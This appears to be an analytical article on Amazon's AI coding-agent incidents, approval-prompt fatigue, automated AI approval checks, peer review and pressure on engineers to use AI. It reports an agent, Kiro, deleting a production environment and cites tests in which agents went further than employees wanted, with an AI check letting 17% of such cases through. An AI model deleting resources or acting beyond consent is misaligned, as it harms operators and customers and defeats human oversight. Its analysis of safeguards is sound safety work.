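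Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and linked 80 of them to automatic approval and 31 to uninformative prompts. In one example, an agent asked to run `setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. If Quinn's unconfirmed account of a CloudFormation replacement is right, the engineer might have seen an ordinary update command that didn't mention deletion.

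### Why people stop checking

Brandwine, the Amazon Security vice-president, doubts that approval prompts can work for long. In the interview reported by The Next Web, Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve or reject agents' actions start by doing a good job, then do an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compared them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually fail to respond to a real emergency.

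This argument draws on normalisation of deviance, a concept Brandwine spoke about at an AWS conference in 2017. People in an organisation take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. With agents, the shortcut might be approving commands without reading them or trusting a broad pattern to avoid interruptions.

If one request in 1,000 is destructive, an engineer who approves 100 requests without reading them has about a 90% chance of approving nothing destructive (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If nothing goes wrong, the engineer will probably conclude, correctly for those 100 requests, that reading them would have been a waste of time.

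The cost appears only over a larger number of requests. Out of 10,000, ten would be destructive, and the number that get through depends on how many the reviewer catches:

missed requests = destructive requests × (1 − share caught)

A reviewer who catches 90% misses one of the ten, compared with five for a reviewer who catches 50%. Either reviewer could allow an outage, because a single deletion may be enough to cause one.

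Real reviewers may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command shown in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

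| Share of destructive requests caught | Missed out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 90% (hypothetical) | 1 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 5 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | about 8 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts) | 9 or 10 |

The fall from 17% to 5% supports Brandwine's claim that people get worse with repetition. But the testers did poorly from the start, so tiredness can't be the main explanation. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much, since they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer with access to a real production database has more reason to pay attention. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check as the default for many customers.

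A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because careful reviewers also approve most requests when few deserve refusal. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without thinking. In the example above, though, only ten requests in 10,000 deserve refusal, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

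According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee described reading nothing at all when they had three hours left to deliver something.

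Code reviewers show a similar drift toward approval. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people's reviews of agents' code through 2025, and found that 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. As with the original finding, this may be partly because the code improved.

There is also evidence that people pay attention when a request looks dangerous. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. These two figures don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous, but they suggest that people engage more with a description of what the agent intends to do than with a line of code.

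### Letting software approve instead

Amazon and Anthropic now both offer a way to take most of these decisions away from the engineer. In February, AWS defended Kiro by saying that the tool asked the user first, but by November it was offering "Approve for me", a Kiro mode designed to ask much less often. In this mode, an AI model evaluates any action that the user's rules don't cover. It approves actions that seem safe, blocks those that seem unsafe, and refers unclear cases to the user.

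This may well be an improvement. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. In the earlier example, the check would miss about one destructive request in ten, while the testers would have missed eight or nine.

The check did somewhat worse on actions that real agents had attempted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic tested it on 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" something as consent to delete it. An engineer who asked Kiro to fix a faulty environment could run into the same ambiguity.

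Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, though the experiment gives little reason to expect that they will do it well. The advice makes more sense if the reviewer sees only a few such changes and knows the system.

Asking engineers to write rules in advance may not work better than asking them to approve each action. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI model. People can be as careless about a rule as about an approval prompt, and a careless rule applies to every later command. This is a reason to have a security team write the most important bans, as appears to happen under Amazon's layered policies.

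### What training could change

Amazon has not said what its staff training contains. A useful course would cover the circumstances of the December incident. It could teach engineers to check, before starting an agent, whether they are in production and which role the agent will use. They could practise spotting a replacement in a CloudFormation change set, or a trust pattern that covers more than it seems to. They could also learn to tell the agent when customers depend on a system, since Brandwine reported much better results from doing so.

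Warnings alone probably wouldn't make engineers much more careful. Wu and colleagues asked developers whether they knew of any security or privacy incidents, or worrying practices, involving coding agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users of agents may both hear more stories and approve more requests, so this doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the risks is enough to make engineers careful. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

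Teaching a specific habit looks more promising. In the same survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the agent's changes were less likely to approve destructive commands. This is only weak evidence that the habit helps, because careful people may do both. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants ran tests and inspected results but didn't do the check that would have exposed the hidden defect. A general instruction to be careful wouldn't have told them what evidence to look for. For production changes, a course could teach engineers to ask for the list of resources that a command will delete, and to refuse the command if they can't get one.

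Amazon's doctrine that good intentions need mechanisms to back them gives the company a reason to doubt training as a safeguard. A mechanism here is a process or tool that produces the right result even when someone is tired or in a hurry. The engineer in December presumably already intended to keep Cost Explorer running, so a course on the importance of protecting production would encourage an intention that engineers already have.

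By that standard, training is the weakest of the safeguards Amazon named. In the example with ten destructive requests, a course that raised an engineer's catch rate from 50% to 70% would reduce the misses from five to three. A permission rule that forbade those ten actions would reduce the misses to zero, and would still work after the engineer had forgotten the course or left the company. Training also doesn't give anyone more time. The interviewee with three hours left already knew that nobody was reading the code.

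Still, the mechanisms depend on skilled people, who have to write the agent's role, decide which commands count as destructive, and understand the changes that colleagues ask them to approve. Amazon's course would make peer review and permissions work better if it teaches those skills. But if it mainly reminds engineers to supervise their agents, it relies further on good intentions, which are unreliable according to the doctrine.

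### Who answers for the agent

Brandwine's alternative to approving every step is "accountability end to end", in which the company tracks who is responsible for an agent's work. Amazon's logs record that "this agent did this on behalf of Eric", not "Eric did this", but Eric is still accountable for the result. According to The Next Web, Amazon wants the distinction to make people think about how they deploy AI without making them afraid to use it.

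Such a log helps investigators distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

The log doesn't stop the agent from doing anything, however. Accountability prevents an outage only if the prospect of answering for one makes the engineer more careful, and that incentive is weak when outages are rare. If an agent causes an outage once in 10,000 tasks and an engineer gives it 50 tasks a week, the engineer can expect one outage in nearly four years. An engineer with a deadline this week may reasonably focus more on the deadline, even though a company with thousands of engineers making the same choice will have outages regularly.

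A more serious objection is that the rule makes engineers responsible for tools they were pressed to use. Holding people responsible is fair to the extent that they had control. An engineer who turned off Kiro's prompts in production, against the documentation's warning, is much more responsible than one whose manager expected them to use Kiro and whose role someone else had misconfigured. The log entry would be the same in both cases, because it records on whose behalf the agent acted but not who chose the tool or set its permissions.

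IBM has made a related criticism of human approval, according to The Next Web. It called for people to be accountable at every stage of AI development and warned that putting a human in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". The criticism applies well to authorisation prompts. An engineer asked to approve thousands of commands will probably miss some harmful ones, so the prompts don't give the company much protection, but they do let it blame the engineer for what follows.

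"End to end" could resolve this objection if Amazon means it literally, because the people who built Kiro, configured the role and set the deadline would also be accountable for their parts. But in the one example Brandwine is reported to have given, an agent's script causes an outage and responsibility falls on whoever deployed the agent.

### Brandwine's doubts and mandatory peer review

In February, AWS presented mandatory peer review as a safeguard. Four months later, Brandwine, one of Amazon's most senior security engineers, argued that human approval soon becomes unreliable. These positions are compatible because Brandwine was criticising asking people to approve agents' actions repeatedly. Brandwine would keep human approval where it is absolutely needed, and access to live systems is a strong candidate.

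A second person also has some advantages over the operator, because they haven't spent the afternoon clicking through the same agent's prompts and don't have the same deadline. If engineers rarely need direct access to production, each request is unusual enough to deserve attention.

The conflict returns if the requests become routine. At one or two an hour, a colleague would see 50 within about a week. That is probably less tiring than seeing 50 in one session, but the colleague would still learn that almost all of them are fine. Keeping the requests rare isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

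AWS could test its reviewers with Anthropic's method. It could occasionally send them fake requests to delete something important, which would do nothing if approved, and count how many they refuse. AWS could then see whether reviewers were getting worse over time and which kinds of request they tended to miss.

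## The retail division's 90-day rules for risky changes

AWS described its safeguards only briefly, but much more is public about the rules Amazon's online store adopted in March 2026. The store is a separate division with its own engineers and systems, so if its outages had similar causes, the weaknesses reported at AWS were probably not limited to one team or to Kiro.

### The outages of 2 and 5 March

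Business Insider reported most of the details from internal Amazon documents, and NDTV summarised its article. On 2 March, Amazon's store showed customers incorrect delivery times at checkout. According to the documents, this led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide, and its AI coding assistant, Q, contributed to the problem.

The outage on 5 March led to far more lost orders, 6.3 million. It followed a production change that someone deployed without using a formal documentation and approval process. NDTV's account mentions no AI tool in connection with it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the store was broken for six hours, during which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information.

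These figures are presumably estimates, because a company can't count lost orders directly. It can compare actual orders with the number expected at that time of day, but some customers probably came back later, so the permanent loss may have been smaller. The 2 March figures also imply about 13 errors for every lost order. Unlike a broken checkout, which stops every shopper, a wrong delivery date puts off only some.

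Roytburg relayed a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents that week. The other two remain largely undescribed. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who then ran the store's technology, told staff that the trend went back to the third quarter of 2025.

### Controlled friction

Treadwell responded with a 90-day "code safety reset", which he said would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. This means extra steps that make a change slower and harder to release, added only where a mistake would be especially harmful. The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples.

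In *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant and visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, made the general case for slowing down. Olejnik objected to "speed for its own sake", though not to using AI to write software, and warned that a company moving too quickly could skip safety checks and suffer long outages or lose data.

According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review their work, use an internal tool for documenting and approving changes, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a news aggregator's summary, names the internal tool as Modeled Change Management and also mentions audits by executives, reportedly directors and vice-presidents.

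The second reviewer was probably the main addition to code review, since Amazon already required a colleague to check most changes. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how good the first one is:

share of bad changes caught = 1 − (1 − share one reviewer catches)²

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad changes will together catch 84% if they work independently. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and at that rate two independent reviewers would catch about 25%. In practice, a pair may catch fewer, because each may relax knowing the other is checking too, and both may miss the same subtle error.

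An unnamed Amazon engineer told Fortune that people relied on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. This is one person's impression and may not describe the teams that run Tier-1 systems. If it does, the second approval required by the rule would add little scrutiny. The rule also roughly doubles the reviewing work on those systems. Amazon had cut about 14,000 jobs in October, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg.

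Modeled Change Management has the clearest connection to what went wrong. The change that led to the 5 March outage skipped a formal documentation and approval process, and the reset required engineers to use a tool for documenting and approving changes. The skipped process was probably the same one, in which case Amazon already had the right control but let people bypass it. Requiring the tool fixes this only if the release software blocks changes without an approved record, and it is unclear from the press accounts whether it did.

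Fatigue and trust in a colleague's judgement don't affect an automated reliability check, but it can catch only the mistakes its rules cover. One useful rule would stop a change from reaching every marketplace at once, which would reduce the damage from a faulty change even if nobody had noticed the fault.

The executive audits work more slowly. A vice-president who reviews last month's changes is too late to stop any outage they caused, but may find that a team regularly releases changes without approval. A team that skips the process has often done so before without harm, so an audit could reveal the habit before it leads to an outage like the one on 5 March. Audits also give managers a reason to enforce the rules when a deadline is close.

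### Deterministic and agentic safeguards

The reset was temporary. Treadwell wrote that Amazon would "in parallel" invest in more durable solutions, including "both deterministic and agentic safeguards". NDTV presented these safeguards as part of the three-month reset, but Treadwell's wording suggests longer-term work that would eventually replace the extra reviews.

A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule, such as "Reject any change to a Tier-1 system without an approved record", so it gives the same answer every time it checks the same change. An agentic safeguard would use an AI agent to judge whether a change is dangerous. The agent might notice a problem that no rule covers, but it could also approve a change on one run and object to it on the next.

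Each kind suits a different March outage. The fixed rule above would have stopped the 5 March change without anyone needing to understand what the change did. It would be less useful against the incident in which, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, because a change based on bad advice can still have a complete record and two approvals. An AI reviewer might catch such a change by comparing it with how the system currently works. But if the reviewer relied on the same wiki page, it might well approve the change.

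Amazon has not explained how it would combine AI review with fixed rules. The safest arrangement would let an AI reviewer block a change but never waive a fixed rule. The reviewer's mistakes would then delay engineers but could not release a change that the rules forbid.

### What Amazon disputed

The Financial Times linked the retail outages to AI in its report on the division's 10 March meeting. It reported that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes another listed cause, new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

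Someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this finding to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document, while Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) attributes it to CNBC. Amazon's public post about the coverage doesn't mention the deletion. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong or embarrassing. The original wording is good evidence that somebody preparing the briefing thought AI-assisted changes had contributed to the outages, but it doesn't show how many or how much.

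Amazon published its correction on 11 March, less than three weeks after it first corrected the Financial Times over Kiro. It said that none of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but Amazon didn't specify which.

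Much of this is compatible with the briefing. Amazon counted outages over one week, whereas the briefing described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. One AI-related incident in a week is little evidence of what happened in the previous several months. Amazon and the briefing also used different terms. An "AI-assisted change" could contain no AI-written code if an engineer wrote it by hand after asking an AI tool what to do.

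The wiki incident was presumably the 2 March outage, because the internal documents connected that one with Q and Amazon says only one incident involved AI tools. But Amazon's post doesn't date the incident.

Amazon's claim that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI" is much harder to accept, since Amazon says in the same post that an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Q probably made the mistake more likely, unless it showed the engineer where the advice came from and how old it was. A person reading an old wiki page can often see when it was last edited, or notice that it refers to a system the company no longer uses, but an AI tool may turn the same page into a confident answer with no sign of its age. Amazon could still argue that the wiki was the real problem, because an engineer who had read the page directly might have made the same mistake.

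The post's explanation of why the damage spread is more persuasive. Amazon said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". This is more useful than "user error" alone because it identifies a weakness Amazon can fix, whether the next mistake comes from a person, a wiki or an AI tool. The company also said it had "addressed the issue and updated internal guidance". Guidance may help engineers judge an AI tool's advice, but limiting how far an error can spread would protect the store even when they misjudge it.

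Amazon's post refers to "an AI tool", but Roytburg quoted it the day after publication as saying "an agent", so Amazon may have edited the wording. In both versions, an engineer acted on the tool's advice, so narrower permissions for the tool would not have prevented the outage.

### The senior sign-off

The most widely repeated claim about the March rules was that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times attributed this to Treadwell. The Decoder pointed out that Amazon already did code reviews, but that a separate approval for AI-assisted work would be new.

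Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, and it publicly denied any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It also described the 10 March meeting as a regular weekly review by retail technology teams.

The two-reviewer rule most likely applied to everyone who changed Tier-1 systems, with or without AI. If so, Amazon could truthfully deny that it had introduced a special requirement for AI users, even though an engineer who used AI to change one of those systems in March did face a new approval requirement. The post doesn't mention the 90-day reset or that Amazon had tightened approvals.

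Treadwell may have proposed the senior sign-off and then dropped it, or the newspaper that reported it may have misunderstood a narrower plan. Canadian Occupational Safety reported that Amazon denied requiring sign-off on "every" AI-assisted change, which would still allow a requirement for some of them. But the denial in Rogelberg's article has no such qualification, so the word "every" is weak evidence of a partial rule.

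A rule that applies to certain systems is easier to enforce than one that applies to changes made with AI tools. Amazon knows which of its systems are Tier-1, but it can't always tell whether an engineer asked an AI tool for advice before typing a change by hand. The engineer on 2 March might not have thought of the work as AI-assisted. A rule for AI-assisted changes also would not have applied to the 5 March outage if, as it appears, AI played no part in it. That outage accounted for about 98% of the orders lost on the two days.

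A senior engineer's approval would have one advantage over a second ordinary review, because someone who has worked on a system for years is more likely to recognise an outdated wiki page. Amazon could get much of that benefit by requiring one of the two reviewers to know the system well, whatever their rank.

### Comparison with AWS

The table compares the two retail outages with the Kiro incident, assuming that the wiki incident was the one on 2 March.

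| | AWS, December 2025 | Retail, 2 March | Retail, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI tool did | Kiro deleted an environment, according to employees | Q gave bad advice that an engineer followed | No AI role reported |
| Approval | No second person approved, according to employees | Not reported | The change skipped the formal process |
| Why the damage was possible or spread | The engineer's role was too broad, according to Amazon | Amazon's systems let the error spread too far | Not reported |

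The clearest similarity is that someone in each division changed a live system without an approval that Amazon normally expected. The 5 March outage suggests that this weakness was not confined to AI tools, which gives some support to Amazon's argument that a person could also have caused the December outage. The weakness is also a reason to worry about agents, because they can use any gap in the approval process that an engineer can.

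The retail incidents provide no evidence about the other main weakness reported at AWS, that agents worked with their operators' permissions. Nobody has said what permissions Q had in March, and its permissions would hardly matter if it only gave advice.

After the Kiro report, an AWS spokesperson said that the earlier incident, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, had happened outside AWS. If so, it may have been part of the trend Treadwell described, though neither Amazon nor the press has made that connection.

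AWS announced "mandatory peer review for production access", while the retail division added reviewers to code changes and required a record of each change. Code reviewers don't see direct commands, and AWS's rule may not apply to automated releases, so each rule could miss what the other covers. Modeled Change Management might have helped in the Kiro incident if it also covered direct commands.

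### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the date of the meeting, it ended in about the second week of June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it dropped the rules, extended them or replaced them with the promised automated safeguards. Canadian Occupational Safety called the reset a large-scale experiment in putting human checks back into AI-accelerated software development, but Amazon has not published incident figures for the period or any other results.

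The closest thing to a result is a remark by Treadwell in a profile on Amazon's website. He called Prime Day 2026, the store's annual sale, "our cleanest, smoothest event to date". This is some evidence of reliability, because the sale puts the store under unusual load. But Treadwell was praising his own division, gave no figures and did not mention the reset. Amazon also prepares for Prime Day far in advance, so a smooth sale may be weak evidence of how reliable the store is in ordinary weeks.

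A fall in outages after March would not by itself prove that the rules worked. Amazon introduced them after an exceptionally bad week, and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. The rules also slow engineers down, so they release fewer changes. If engineers released 30% fewer changes and each was as risky as before, outages caused by changes would fall by about 30% without any improvement in review. To judge the rules, Amazon would need to compare outages per change before and after they took effect, and weigh any benefit against the delays to useful improvements.

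If the temporary rules lapsed, the store would depend on whatever safeguards Amazon had built by then. Amazon could fairly easily have a fixed check for an approved record ready within three months. An AI reviewer reliable enough to replace a person on payment systems would be much harder to build, and a sensible company would run it alongside human reviewers for some time before relying on it.

Treadwell has since moved to AWS. AWS chief executive Matt Garman, Brown and Treadwell told employees in a set of notes that Treadwell would take over its computing and machine learning services on 1 August 2026. Garman credited him with promoting "a culture of operational excellence". Treadwell, who introduced the retail rules, could therefore require similar ones for a large part of AWS, though Amazon has not said that he has done so.

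## What the missing controls show about how the tools were deployed

AWS and Amazon's retail division both tightened their approval rules only after something had gone wrong. This suggests that Amazon gave engineers AI tools before it had suitable controls for them. For AWS, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Coding agents worked with their operators' permissions.
2. In both reported incidents, engineers acted without the second person's approval that they would normally have needed.
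3. AWS made peer review for production access mandatory only afterwards.
4. Amazon's management was pressing engineers to use AI.
5. Therefore, the tools spread faster than the controls for them.

A simple formula gives "faster" a definite meaning:

expected outages = changes that agents make in production × chance that one change causes an outage

Controls keep up if the chance that a change causes an outage falls at least as fast as the number of changes rises. If agents make three times as many changes, each change must be a third as likely to cause an outage to keep the number of outages level. Amazon has published neither figure, so the argument depends on indirect evidence.

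### The evidence on permissions and approval

The claim about permissions comes from unnamed employees who spoke to the Financial Times. Amazon partly supported it by saying the engineer had broader permissions than expected. But the employees described how Amazon treated its AI tools in general, while Amazon admitted a fault in one role. The evidence is therefore good for the December outage but only moderate for a general practice.

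Only the employees have said that no second person approved the changes. Amazon didn't deny it, and its decision to require peer review afterward suggests that no colleague had approved Kiro's work. The evidence about the earlier incident is weak because nobody has said publicly what Q Developer did or what approval it would have needed.

The timing of the peer review rule is the most secure premise because it comes from Amazon itself. The new rule shows that an engineer could previously act alone in production. It does not show that engineers often did, because a company can make compulsory something that most of its teams already do.

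### The push to use AI

The pressure on engineers is better documented, although much of the evidence dates from after the December outage.

The clearest early example is a memo that Reuters described in *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), about three weeks before the outage. In it, Peter DeSantis, a senior vice-president at AWS, and Treadwell of the retail division told staff that Kiro was now Amazon's "recommended AI-native development tool". Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more. A spokesperson confirmed the memo was genuine.

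Kiro was then four months old. The two executives asked engineers for feedback to improve it, so Amazon was partly using its own staff to test the product. Many software companies do this, and it can expose faults before customers encounter them. But a new agent needs tighter limits on a live system than on a test system, and none appear in the published parts of the memo.

Amazon did restrict outside tools. In October 2025 it marked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, which drew on Business Insider's reporting, teams needed formal approval to use outside AI tools for production code, and Amazon pushed them to use Kiro instead.

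Amazon was already controlling which AI tools engineers used, but that is different from controlling what a tool could do once it was running. Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code both run on Claude models, yet engineers needed special permission to use Claude Code, while Amazon recommended Kiro. Amazon may have had good reasons for this, such as keeping company code away from other firms, but it did nothing to stop Kiro from deleting an environment.

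Many engineers disliked the policy. In one internal discussion, about 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Claude Code, according to a summary of Business Insider's report posted on the technology news forum Slashdot. Amazon later opened Codex and Claude Code to staff, but said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

Gizmodo noted in February 2026 that Amazon had reportedly told employees it wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The target may not have required much change. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in 2025 that around 80% of developers were already using AI "in some way" every day, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. His figure may have included people who only asked a chatbot questions. Even so, an engineer could meet a weekly target with a few minutes'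 work in a test system.

Monitoring individual employees probably mattered more. The Information, a technology news site, reported that an internal system called Clarity recorded employees' office attendance and how often they used AI tools. Bansal (2026) interviewed more than half a dozen current and former corporate employees for the Guardian article *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*. They described dashboards that managers used to follow their teams' AI use, and one engineer's superior said he checked a dashboard daily. Another employee said the template for promotion documents now asked how the candidate had used AI.

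Amazon's spokesperson told Bansal, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools", and said the company did not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. The employees' accounts can still be true, because managers can track who uses an optional tool, and people worried about their jobs will probably use it if they know they are being tracked.

Bansal's interviews also include some evidence about training, one of the safeguards Amazon named. A user experience researcher said that most of Amazon's AI training videos were optional and that live sessions always focused on building something as quickly as possible. Trainers advised people to review each step before letting the AI start building, but in several sessions the instructor said trainees could ask the AI to check its own work. These may not be the courses AWS engineers took, and the researcher gave no dates. If the courses were typical,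 Amazon was teaching staff to use AI quickly and saying much less about how to limit it.

An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees by their activity on Kiro. According to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, some staff climbed it by giving agents needless work, which used up tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Treadwell told employees that the leaderboard had raised costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

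Amazon said that a group of employees had built Kirorank and that it was "not a formal or approved tool", which distances management from the leaderboard. But 404 Media reported that Amazon's official announcement gave a different reason for closing it, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. This is the most direct evidence that pressure from managers led someone to run AI tools for no useful purpose.

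Pressure to use agents creates risk when engineers respond by giving them real work that the engineers would otherwise have done more carefully themselves. Pointless tasks are not necessarily dangerous, since summarising the same document 50 times can't take down Cost Explorer.

In October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 roles, or about 4% of its corporate workforce. It said it wanted "fewer layers and more ownership" to move as quickly as possible. In January, Amazon (2026) announced about 16,000 more cuts.

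Some engineers blamed the cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, but Amazon disputes that they caused more outages. Only the October cuts could have affected the December outage, and it's unclear whether they did. Amazon gave most of the affected employees 90 days to find another job inside the company, so many were still on the payroll in mid-December. Nobody has said whether the Cost Explorer team lost anyone. An engineer might treat a second approval as the kind of bureaucracy the company wanted to remove, but this is speculation, since the announcement didn't mention approvals.

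The table separates the pressure that could have affected the December outage from the pressure that came too late.

| Form of pressure | Did it precede the December outage? |
|---|---|
| Chief executive Andy Jassy's email urging staff to use AI "whenever you can" | Yes, June 2025 |
| 14,000 job cuts | Yes, October 2025 |
| Recommendation of Kiro | Yes, November 2025 |
| 80% weekly target | Unknown; reported in February 2026 |
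| Tracking of AI use through Clarity | Unknown; reported in February 2026 |
| Kirorank | Unknown |
| 16,000 further job cuts | No, January 2026 |
| Tracking of token use | No, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*, which dates it to 2026 |

Some employees were already objecting to Amazon's pace on AI before the outage. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025), published on 2 December, reported that they had warned of damage to democracy, jobs and the environment. The letter supports the claim that Amazon was pushing AI hard, but its warnings weren't about agents breaking live systems.

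### From counting use to counting results

Amazon has since changed what it rewards, replacing raw token counts with "normalized deployments", which The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes as AI-generated code that is actually useful. In October 2026 it also revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) explained in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses.

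This removes the reason to run agents pointlessly, but the pressure to be fast remains. An internal retail document obtained by Business Insider set goals for the division's engineers. According to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*, Amazon expected most teams to triple their software release speed, and at least 25 teams were aiming for ten times their previous output. By the formula above, a team that makes ten times as many changes must make each one 90% less risky to avoid more outages.

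Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. If Amazon judges engineers by how much they release, a slow approval hurts them more than it did when Amazon was counting tokens, so software that enforces peer review matters more.

### Four explanations for the missing approval

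Even if Amazon was pushing AI hard, the missing approval may have had another cause. Four explanations are plausible, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon exempted agents from approval | The same change would need approval if an engineer made it by hand; the remedy would mention agents | Employees said Amazon treated AI tools as an extension of the operator | The announced remedy doesn't mention agents |
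| Someone misconfigured one role | The outage was isolated, and correcting the role would fix the problem | Amazon's account of the cause | AWS also added a peer review rule; employees described an earlier incident |
| Engineers had stopped following a rule | People skipped approval with or without AI; the remedy would enforce the old rule | Employees said approval was normal; AWS then made it "mandatory" | Nobody has reported that AWS engineers skipped it routinely |
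| The rules covered code changes but not direct access | Direct commands needed no approval, whoever sent them; the remedy would cover access | AWS's new rule covers "production access", and its published release process covers code | Employees said changes like these normally needed approval |

A deliberate exemption is the explanation most damaging to Amazon, and it has the least support. Treating Kiro as an extension of its operator implies that the operator's rules also apply to Kiro, so engineers who needed a colleague's approval for a change should also have needed it when Kiro made the change. Some managers may have ignored this implication, but no policy exempting agents has come to light.

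A misconfigured role could also explain the missing approval, if AWS required approval only for certain roles and this one wasn't among them. But a misconfigured role doesn't explain the earlier incident, unless someone made a similar mistake there.

Engineers may have drifted away from an existing rule. That would fit the word "mandatory" and the retail outage of 5 March, when someone skipped a formal approval process. It would also resemble the normalisation of deviance that Brandwine has warned about. But the retail division has its own systems and habits, and there is no comparable evidence from AWS.

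Amazon already required code review and the new rule covers access, so the remedy best fits a gap in which code changes needed review but direct access did not. In that case, the employees' statement about normal approval is slightly misleading, because it would describe only code changes or the practice of some teams.

These explanations can also be true together. The most likely combination is that AWS's approval rules left direct access open, a misconfigured role gave one engineer too much of that access, and Kiro inherited it. In that case, nobody at AWS decided to let agents avoid review. The gap predated Kiro, and engineers had mostly avoided causing trouble through it. AWS's mistake was giving those engineers an agent without first checking whether rules that had worked well enough for people would also work for software that chooses its own commands.

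That supports the modest conclusion that AWS deployed agents before adapting its controls to them, but not the stronger claim that it removed checks to speed up adoption. If the misconfigured role fully explains the outage, the outage shows little about how AWS was deploying agents, except that Kiro used its operator's permissions.

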